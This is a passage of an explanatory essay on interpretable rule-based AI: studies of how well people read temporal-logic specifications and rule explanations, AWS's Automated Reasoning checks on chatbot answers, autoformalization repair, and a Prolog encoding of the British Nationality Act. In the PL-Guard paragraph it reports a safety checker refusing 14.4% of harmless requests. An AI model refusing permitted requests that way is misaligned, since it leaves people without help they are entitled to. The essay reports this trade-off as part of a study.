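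A governor is weakest where the rules allow both an action and its opposite, because it can justify whichever one the network proposes. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want it to draw on several ethical traditions, which would probably make such cases more common. An auditor can test for this by asking the governor to justify the opposite decision. If it can, its original justification shows that the decision was permissible, but not why the network made it.

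## Can people read the rules?

An auditor who wants to challenge a rule has to understand what it permits. Marra and colleagues consider neurosymbolic models typically interpretable by design, as long as the reasoning is simple enough and the network's symbols have the right meanings. The driving model did not meet the second condition. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people can work with short rules whose symbols are clear. Its 62 participants checked rules for a robot playing capture the flag and, on average, judged 45% of the cases correctly.

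The robot wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants saw a map and a specification, which is a set of rules that every route the robot takes must satisfy. They judged whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to satisfy. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned about 67 cents per correct answer.

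### The robot that stays at the flag

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with time limits and measured quantities such as distance. Here is a small invented specification of the same kind, for a robot that starts at home:

F≤15(at flag) ∧ F≤30(at home) ∧ G≤30(distance to red > 1)

In English, the robot is at the flag at some point in the first 15 steps, is at home at some point in the first 30, and stays more than one space away from every red player for all 30 steps. Most readers will picture a trip to the flag and back, and conclude that the robot wins. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second condition before it has moved. It can walk to the flag and stay there, obeying every rule without ever winning. The corrected version puts one condition inside the other:

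F≤15(at flag ∧ F≤15(at home)) ∧ G≤30(distance to red > 1)

Now the robot has to be at home within 15 steps *after* a visit to the flag.

Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants made the mistake of looking for one winning route and stopping when they found it. When the rules allowed a loss, participants were wrong more often than right. They did much better when the rules were sound, because they tended to approve whatever they saw. Half of the specifications were sound, so someone who approved all of them unread would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the participants did.

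Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. They preferred the English, but the flaw in the example above is just as easy to miss in English. The rules were also "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", Siu told MIT News (2023).

People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and the data show no difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers.

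The game was artificial and new to everyone, so 45% is not an estimate of how well engineers check real robots. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret the results.

### Drawing routes before answering

The same laboratory then tried a standard teaching technique, making people work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people for a simpler game, in which the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Two of the three groups had to draw three routes that obeyed a specification and won before they could approve it, or one that obeyed it and lost before they could reject it. One of these groups also learned immediately whether each route obeyed the specification.

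| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The figures leave out eight people who gave up. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little or not at all. All three groups beat guessing, but there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have scored 50%. The rise from 45% in the first study therefore doesn't mean that people had got better at the task.

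Without feedback, 34% of the routes that people drew broke the rules. Even people who understood the rules could miss flaws in them. When a specification was flawed, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. They had found good routes, but finding three good routes doesn't show that the rules forbid bad ones. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and check whether the rules would prevent it.

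### Apartment prices with the formula showing

People may not need to check every possible consequence of a rule. Ms Okafor may simply feel better informed after reading the refund rule. A travel agent may learn to predict which claims the airline will pay. An auditor may catch a wrong refusal, and a clerk who works with the system may make better decisions overall. Researchers often treat these four outcomes as one, but a change that improves one can have no effect on another or make it worse.

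This happened in four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The simplest version used two facts about each apartment:

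price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

The formula is arithmetic rather than logic, but it is at least as explicit as a rule. People who saw it were better at predicting the model's output than people who saw a longer formula or none. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a model with eight inputs. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it.

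The formula also made one kind of error harder to catch. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, regardless of how many people could live there. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

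The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. They suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases and hiding the formula until they ask for it.

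The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and they saw only one type of model. The formula was more useful to the researchers, who used it to work out which apartments the model would overprice. They wrote that this would have been harder with a model they could not inspect.

### Rules for an insulin dose

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested if-then rules on healthy volunteers. The volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes, and a fictitious system advised them on whether to change their insulin dose. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, for instance that the system recommended a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have recommended a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had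 been right. A third saw no explanation.

Two experiments had 45 participants each. The first tested whether participants understood the system. In the second, a third of the advice was wrong, and participants had learned from feedback on practice cases that the system made mistakes.

| Outcome | What the researchers measured | Rules compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Participants' own rating of their understanding | Higher |
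| Predicting the system | Naming the factor that decided the advice | Better |
| Predicting the system | Predicting the advice in 30 new situations | No significant difference |
| Catching its errors | How often participants followed the advice, right or wrong | More often |
| Deciding better | How often participants chose the correct dose | No significant difference |

Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their scores on either test of it. Anyone who had only surveyed the users would have concluded that the rules worked well.

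Past examples also made people follow the advice more, and the evidence for this is stronger than for rules. The result for rules only just reached significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one participant who rarely followed the advice. The experiments had about 15 people per group, so they could also have missed a modest improvement in decisions. The rules had little room to help, because people without explanations already named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time. Several participants said they wanted to know why a rule held, the same gap Clancey found in MYCIN's rule against tetracycline.

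### Shorter rule traces

People may find rules hard to read partly because of their length. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations slowed 100 participants down and left them less satisfied. A rule trace can easily become long because it lists every condition the program checked.

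Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, shortened traces in two ways. One of their rules says that a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, it needs water and its head is larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud. If all the flowers in question have spiky leaves, the program can remove that condition. It can also group "water" and "mud" into a single condition, "water or mud". The researchers accept a shortened program if it passes this test for every set of facts F in a chosen collection:

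m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

Here P is the original program, AS gives its conclusions and m does the shortening. Solving P and then shortening the answer must give the same result as shortening P and then solving it.

Just under 100 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then judged six new ones without explanations. People who had seen traces with grouped conditions made fewer mistakes than those who had seen full traces. Removing conditions alone had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who had seen traces with conditions both grouped and removed answered faster. Their confidence didn't change significantly. The overall effect on accuracy was borderline (p = 0.049). Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a trace is better than none.

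The shortening can also mislead auditors, because a condition that is irrelevant to the chosen cases may matter in others. If every refund claim in a sample arrived within the 30-day limit, the method could drop the limit from the explanation. A reader would then wrongly expect the airline to pay a claim made on day 31.

### When the explanation is persuasive

Following bad advice because it comes with an explanation is called over-reliance, and it also happens with explanations other than rules. The 2025 review also describes an experiment by Bansal and co-workers with more than 1,500 people, who accepted an AI system's decisions more often when they came with explanations, even if the decisions were wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a study of architectural styles in which incorrect explanations worsened people's decisions with the AI and their later decisions without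 it.

Newer experiments with explanations written by language models in ordinary prose have produced conflicting results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's prediction were fairly good at telling when to rely on it. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy didn't improve. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis that found much the same for explanations that use rules or list important factors.

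*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model answered 60% correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while people who also read its explanations got 72.5%. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones:

0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725

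Explanations can help people catch errors. They help with LSAT questions probably because each question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A passenger who reads "you accepted a replacement flight" also needs to see the email to check it.

People seem to want to see the documents behind an AI's verdict. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 participants could open these documents, and they overwhelmingly called them the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. But people who already trusted the AI may have seen no need to look further, so this doesn't show that explanations cause reliance.

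These newer results are more encouraging for explanations in general than for rules. The LSAT explanations were prose, and the best recent result for rule traces comes from comparing one kind of trace with another.

### Are specialists better readers?

Perhaps none of this matters much if the intended readers are specialists. Passengers benefit when inspectors read aviation regulations, even though they don't read the regulations themselves. Some evidence supports this. Siu and colleagues cite Vinter's finding that years of experience with formal methods best predicted correct interpretation. They also cite a 2014 study of students on a specification course, who interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 63% on the harder task of interpreting incomplete operations.

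Expertise doesn't prevent basic mistakes in temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist's introduction to the subject contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked in formal methods. Both groups made similar errors, and translating English into logic caused the most.

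Specialists' opinions are also weaker evidence than their performance. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. These ratings are encouraging, but like the Lincoln specialists' confidence, they reflect how informed people felt rather than how well they performed.

Siu and colleagues point out, though, that formal-methods researchers mostly write rules and get little practice at finding ways around them. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living. Hurley and colleagues' own experiments therefore don't show how well a trained auditor would do.

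An auditor could also use a solver to search for a route that obeys the capture-the-flag rules but fails to win. It would soon find one in which the robot stands at the flag. However, somebody first has to translate the definition of winning from English into logic, and Greenman and colleagues found the most errors in that direction of translation. Other goals are much harder to define, such as Hurley and colleagues' example of telling a robot to watch out for nearby cyclists.

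*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of the translation. The user labels examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, and the program keeps only the formulas that fit. It then looks for an example that satisfies some of the remaining formulas but not others, and the user labels that one next. For a delivery robot, the user might accept a pickup followed by a delivery but reject a pickup and a delivery at the same moment. In the flag game, the program could show the robot waiting at the flag, and the user would decide whether that counts as a win, which is much easier than deciding whether the formula is right. The method assumes that the user knows the intended behaviour and labels the examples correctly.

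## Amazon's logic checks on chatbot answers

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary English rather than formulas, and many now run chatbots that answer questions about those policies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests such answers with a solver. It has been generally available since August 2025. Language models first translate the policy into logic, and people can correct the result. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into the same logic, and the solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy.

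An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service and test it. Most of them work for AWS. One of their examples is an airline whose chatbot wrongly tells staff that a customer is eligible for a refund. The service doesn't block such an answer. It returns a verdict, and the airline's own software decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or pass the question to a person. (For the actions of AI agents, Amazon has separate permission rules.)

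### From a policy to rules

The service translates the policy once, in advance:

1. It splits the document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them.
3. If a rule is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.
4. The service merges the results. Variables with similar descriptions become one, and variables that share a name but differ in meaning get new names.

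One of the test policies sets the admission fees for a park. Its sentence about the low season, when visitors pay 75% of the regular fee, becomes:

(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

The symbol => means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. Step 3 catches broken syntax, but a well-formed rule can still have the wrong meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed but not that it matches what the user meant.

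Each variable also has an English description, and the later translations depend heavily on it. AWS's customer guide *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a variable for length of service. If the description says only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. If it enters 2, the solver will find that 2 is less than the 12 months required for parental leave and reject a correct answer. AWS suggests having a language model rewrite documents in narrative or legal prose as plain rules before uploading them. That makes the rules easier to extract, but it adds another translation that can change the meaning.

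People can then optionally vet the rules, but reading them all is rarely realistic. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and the volunteers in the capture-the-flag experiments had trouble with far fewer. The service therefore offers other ways to find mistakes. It flags contradictory rules and unused variables, links each rule to the sentences in the document that support it, and uses the solver to generate situations that the rules allow. In the mortgage example in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the user decides whether each situation could really happen, without having to read any formulas, as with the delivery robot.

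### Three translations of every answer

When the chatbot answers a question, language models divide the exchange into premises and a conclusion. For example, in "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park," the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that they can enter.

Three models translate each exchange separately, and a solver compares the results. It compares meanings, so "at least $50" and "not less than $50" count as the same. For a premise P and a conclusion C, the confidence score is the share of translations T that meet two conditions:

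T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The symbol ⊨ means "implies", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. The crossed-out version means "does not imply". The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P would satisfy the first one whatever the conclusion. If two models translate an answer as "entry not allowed" and the third as "entry allowed", the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the service goes ahead only with a score of 3/3.

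The comparison takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average and catches only disagreements. If a vague description leads all three models to enter 2 for "2 years", the wrong translation gets a perfect score. The policy doesn't go through this comparison, so an error in the rules affects all three translations equally.

### The seven verdicts

Let M be the logical version of the policy. For the refund policy from the beginning, suppose M has two rules. The airline owes a refund if it cancels a flight and the passenger does not accept a replacement, and it owes none if the passenger accepts one. The service can return these verdicts:

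| Verdict | Condition | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "We cancelled your flight and you turned down the replacement, so we owe you a refund." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You accepted the replacement, so we owe you a refund." |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P implies neither C nor ¬C | "We cancelled your flight, so we owe you a refund." |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You accepted the replacement and also turned it down, so we owe you a refund." |
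| Translation Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "You took our offer, so we owe you nothing." (The offer could be a flight or a voucher.) |
| No Translations | The policy has no variables for the content | "Our lounge opens at six." |
| Too Complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |

The service tests for Impossible first because contradictory statements imply everything. If the premises contradict the policy, the conclusion and its opposite both follow, so the answer would be both Valid and Invalid. Without the second refund rule, the Invalid example would be classified as Satisfiable.

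The service returns the rules that led to a Valid or Invalid verdict. For a Satisfiable verdict, it returns one scenario in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* advises customers to log these details with the question, the answer, the translation and the policy version. An outsider with that log can audit the logical step by running the rules through another solver, which should give the same verdict. To check the translation, they still have to compare the English with the logic.

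A Valid verdict covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the verdict may be Valid. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the sample code in the integration guide ranks No Translations as less serious than Valid. Software that copied this code and looked only at the overall result would treat the answer as approved. The guide also lists sending answers unchecked as one option when they are entirely off topic. A developer can also switch the checks off by accident, since some requests skip them without an error message unless the developer has tagged the text.

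### A senior with $35.40

The park policy has several rules that interact:

- Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount incurs a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and visitors have to buy credits in fives.
- Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
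- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior wants to visit in the low season with $35.40, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Here are the costs with and without credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 for the credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
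| With 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.34** |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short; with 15 credits, the visitor has 6 cents left over. The smaller discount costs the visitor $5.625, but the credits save $6. The verdict is Satisfiable, and the two scenarios differ in whether the visitor buys credits, which the chatbot had overlooked.

An and colleagues gave the same question to two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both approved the chatbot's answer. The models calculated the $35.75 correctly, but dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without calculating the cost with credits.

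The solver's result also depends on how the policy is worded. The translation applies the tax to the money the visitor actually spends. If "final expense" instead meant the whole $38.125, including the part covered by credits, the tax would be $3.81 and the total $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right. Somebody at the park has to choose between these readings, because the solver can't.

### The main test

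For the main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. They created wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The test had 377 answers that should be judged Valid and 186 that should not, including some to questions that the documents don't answer. They ran each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in all, using policies that nobody had vetted.

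They report three main measures:

- Soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)
- Precision = right answers approved / all answers approved
- Recall = right answers approved / all right answers

They compared the service with language models acting as judges. A judge gets the document, the question and the answer, and gives its verdict without a solver. They also tested earlier systems that translate a problem into logic, such as LINC and Logic-LM.

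| Checker | Right answers approved, out of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
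| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |

Only Amazon's service and LINC reached the team's target of 99% soundness. Amazon's service failed to produce a verdict in five decisions, compared with 696 for LINC and 1,149 for Logic-LM, which shows an improvement in turning ordinary text into usable logic. Using three translations instead of one cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals almost in half.

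The single judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. It approved nearly four times as many right answers as Amazon's service. The service approved only 179 answers, so the difference in precision, 94.4% versus 92.7%, could easily be due to chance.

### Ninety-nine percent of what?

Soundness is the share of all decisions, including rejections, that are not wrong approvals. A checker that rejects everything therefore scores 100%. In this test, a program that approved 3% of the answers at random would score about 99.0%, because a third of the answers were wrong and so only about 1% of its decisions would be wrong approvals. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report recall.

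They chose soundness because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, want to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. But someone who has just received a Valid verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be wrong. In the test, 10 of 179 Valid verdicts were wrong, or about one in 18.

That rate depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If the service approves right and wrong answers at the rates found in the test, about one Valid verdict in 160 would be wrong for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and about one in nine for a chatbot that is right half the time.

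AWS doesn't make these distinctions in its marketing. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), it promised mathematical techniques that "definitively verify compliance" with a policy. In the release notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without explaining how it had measured this. In the main test, the service detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. The advertised figure is much closer to the soundness score. In a later post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS added that the figure applies to "unambiguous translations".

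The test was harder on the service than normal use should be, because AWS expects customers to vet their policies. The wrong answers were also artificial. An and colleagues note that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

To find out how much vetting helps, the team compared the automatic version of Ryanair's refund policy with one that people had corrected. The 62 test items were sentences from the policy and question-answer pairs, some written by a language model and some by three people.

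| | Right answers approved, out of 44 | Wrong answers approved, out of 18 | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting clearly helped, though the vetted version still missed more than half of the right answers. Twenty approvals are too few to establish that wrong ones are rare, because even if one approval in ten were wrong, all twenty would still be right about 12% of the time. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who corrected the policy.

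The work took several person-hours, partly because the policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim one. Although a language model can choose an interpretation, only the airline can confirm which one it intended.

The most instructive error concerned passengers whom the airline had refused to let board. A chatbot answer correctly stated that such a passenger was eligible for a refund, and the service returned Impossible. It cited two rules:

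- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

Both rules match the policy, the first a general statement near the beginning and the second an item in a later list of special circumstances. A person would read the second as an exception to the first. In Amazon's logic, both hold without exception, so they contradict each other for every passenger who was denied boarding. The Pac-Man supervisor's defeasible logic can handle such exceptions, as can Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into rules that decide cases directly. In Amazon's system, somebody has to write the exception into the first rule.

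The error was at least visible. The verdict pointed to the two rules that needed attention, which a model judge would not have done.

### Rewriting answers until they pass

The chatbot can also use the service's feedback to revise its answer. In the park example, the two scenarios would let it change its answer to "not enough, unless you buy 15 credits". An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

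Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, which usually lacked a condition. Within five rounds, 69% of them became Valid, as did 83% of the Invalid ones. Feedback helped much less with ambiguous translations (25%) and not at all with Impossible verdicts, which often result from a fault in the policy.

The service decided which revised answers were Valid, so the 46% is not an independent measure of quality. A separate experiment with ConditionalQA used three models as outside judges. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved 23.6% of the answers. Its soundness, measured against the judges' verdicts, was 89.9%, which means the judges rejected about four in ten of the approved answers. Many of those rejections may have been mistaken, because the same judges had missed two-thirds of the right answers in the main test. The results for the 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable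 are a better sign. The service approved an answer to only one of them, while the three judges approved answers to nine when they supplied the feedback and decided when to stop.

Repeated checking also gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. In the main test, the service approved 1.8% of wrong answers. If an answer stays wrong through three revisions and each check is independent, the chance that at least one of the four checks approves it is 1 − 0.982⁴, or about 7%.

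### Is low recall harmless?

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that approving a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. A chatbot that wrongly promises a 0% loan does real harm, whereas a right answer that fails the check only needs another revision or a human reviewer. In their view, low recall leads to more deferrals rather than more failures, and a Valid verdict is reliable enough to reduce the reviewers' workload.

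The reduction was small in the main test, where the service approved 179 of 1,689 answers and left 89% for revision or review. A rejection was also weak evidence that an answer was wrong, since 64% of the rejected answers were right, compared with 67% of all answers.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many times worse a wrong approval is than a needless deferral. Call that ratio c, and assume that human reviewers make no mistakes. The single model judge approved 453 more right answers than the service and 39 more wrong ones, so the service is better than the judge only if c is above 453/39, or about 12. Sending every answer to a person would avoid the service's ten wrong approvals but add 169 deferrals, so the service is better than full review only if c is below 169/10, or about 17.

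With an unvetted policy, the service was the best of the three options only if a wrong approval was between 12 and 17 times as bad as a needless deferral. These limits are rough because there were so few wrong approvals, and they ignore the value of the feedback. Still, a false promise about a loan is surely more than 17 times as bad as a delay, so human review is the best option in such cases, going by these figures. The team's defence is much stronger for vetted policies, where the service approved more right answers and, in one small test, no wrong ones.

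Other logic-based checkers face the same trade-off. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji and Wang (2026) built one that decides whether a chatbot should comply with a request. A language model estimates the probability of each predicate, and explicit rules combine the estimates. The system complied with 0.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 6.0% for a model judge, but it refused 14.4% of harmless ones, compared with 5.2% for the judge.

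### Correcting the translation

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two tools in June meant to make vetting easier. One proposes changes to the rules until the policy passes the customer's tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions that lead to ambiguous translations. A person has to approve every change.

In its post on refinement, AWS demonstrates the first tool on a policy that wrongly made a part-time employee with eight months' service eligible for parental leave. The translation was correct, but the only relevant rule granted leave to anyone with more than six months' service. AWS suggests asking the tool to add a rule that makes part-time employees ineligible. Adding that rule alone would recreate the denied-boarding problem, because the old rule would still grant leave that the new one denies. The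 tool therefore also has to narrow the old rule. Customers who have written a test for this case will see whether it did, but mistakes that no test covers will remain.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, presented a method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that needs no tests. It works like translating a letter into French and back to see whether the meaning survives:

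1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates the new English into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, a model judge decides which translation first lost the meaning, and the system redoes that step and the ones after it. The team tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas were equivalent.

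| Translator | Judge | Traffic, before and after repair | Wildlife, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% → 85.3% | 62.3% → 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% → 82.7% | 67.1% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% → 90.7% | 67.1% → 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was a poor judge here because it nearly always attributed the fault to the first translation. Its instructions were to check the three steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the team told it to consider all three together, the share of traffic rules for which it identified the first step as the source of the fault fell from 84% to 9%.

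Equivalent formulas suggest that the translation is right but don't prove it. One of the researchers compared 25 formulas with the original rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 formulas that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. Most failures were therefore false alarms, and the sample is too small to show that formulas that pass are more likely to be faithful. A separate language model compared the English texts, and its results gave the method more support. It flagged changes in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that failed as in rules that passed. Among rules that passed, it flagged about 15% both before and after repair, so the repairs don't seem to have simply forced the formulas to agree.

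The method cannot detect an omission that carries through every translation. Suppose the first translation of the refund rule drops the condition about accepting a replacement. The English version will then read, "If the airline cancels a flight, it owes a refund." The second formula will match the first, and both will be wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that translating back is not always a reliable test, and instead compares the original and the translation clause by clause.

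Exceptions also remain difficult. They were among the rules the system most often failed to repair, because the translation back into English tended to turn an exception into a positive statement. Amrollahi and colleagues also check each rule in isolation. Both of the airline's rules on denied boarding could pass such a check, since each faithfully translates its own sentence.

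## Nationality law as executable rules

The airline's two rules on denied boarding contradicted each other because neither mentioned the other. Statutes are written similarly, with a general rule in one section and its exceptions in another. A group at Imperial College London had to deal with this in the 1980s when it turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the work. Robert Kowalski, a co-author, was a leading figure in logic programming, where a program is a set of logical rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

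Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without a lawyer's help. The whole translation came to about 500 rules in the language Prolog. The group chose this Act partly because it was so new that it had no case law.

Section 1(1) deals with children born in the country. As a rule, it reads roughly:

Person *p* becomes a British citizen on date *d*, under section 1(1), if

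- *p*'s place of birth is in the United Kingdom,
- *d* is *p*'s date of birth,
- *d* is 1 January 1983 (when the Act took effect) or later,
- and on *d* at least one of *p*'s parents was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

The program worked backwards from the question and answered "why" and "how" questions, as MYCIN did. In one example, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen the following January. The program prompts the user to name Peter's father, because the father's status could determine Peter's. Unlike MYCIN's team, the group didn't have to interview experts to find the rules, because Parliament had already written them down.

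Translating nationality law into executable rules took a lot of trial and error, because later sections kept changing what earlier ones meant. Under section 50, a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when its parents marry. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so every rule that mentioned parents needed revision.

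### When failure to prove counts as "no"

Section 11 contains a real "unless". It gave citizenship to people who had held an older form of it and had the right to live in Britain. People who met a further condition P were excluded, unless they also met Q. The group wrote this as two rules, where the arrow means "if":

Acquires(x) ← Qualifies(x) ∧ not Prevented(x)

Prevented(x) ← P(x) ∧ not Q(x)

In this program, "not Q" holds when every way of proving Q has failed, a rule called negation as failure. If the program cannot prove that an exception applies to Peter, it treats the exception as not applying.

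The solver for Ms Okafor's refund left the matter open when it lacked a fact, whereas Prolog still gives an answer. Prolog also supplies the "only if" that the refund rule lacked, since it treats anyone who satisfies none of the rules for acquiring citizenship as not a citizen. That is safe only if the rules cover every route to citizenship, and Sergot and colleagues warn that it is notoriously hard in law to be sure of having found every relevant provision.

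Abandoned babies showed how badly the method can go wrong. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation is "not (the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent)". If both negations mean failure to prove, the program reasons like this:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so it can't prove that either of them qualified.
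2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It therefore finds the contrary shown, and denies the baby citizenship.

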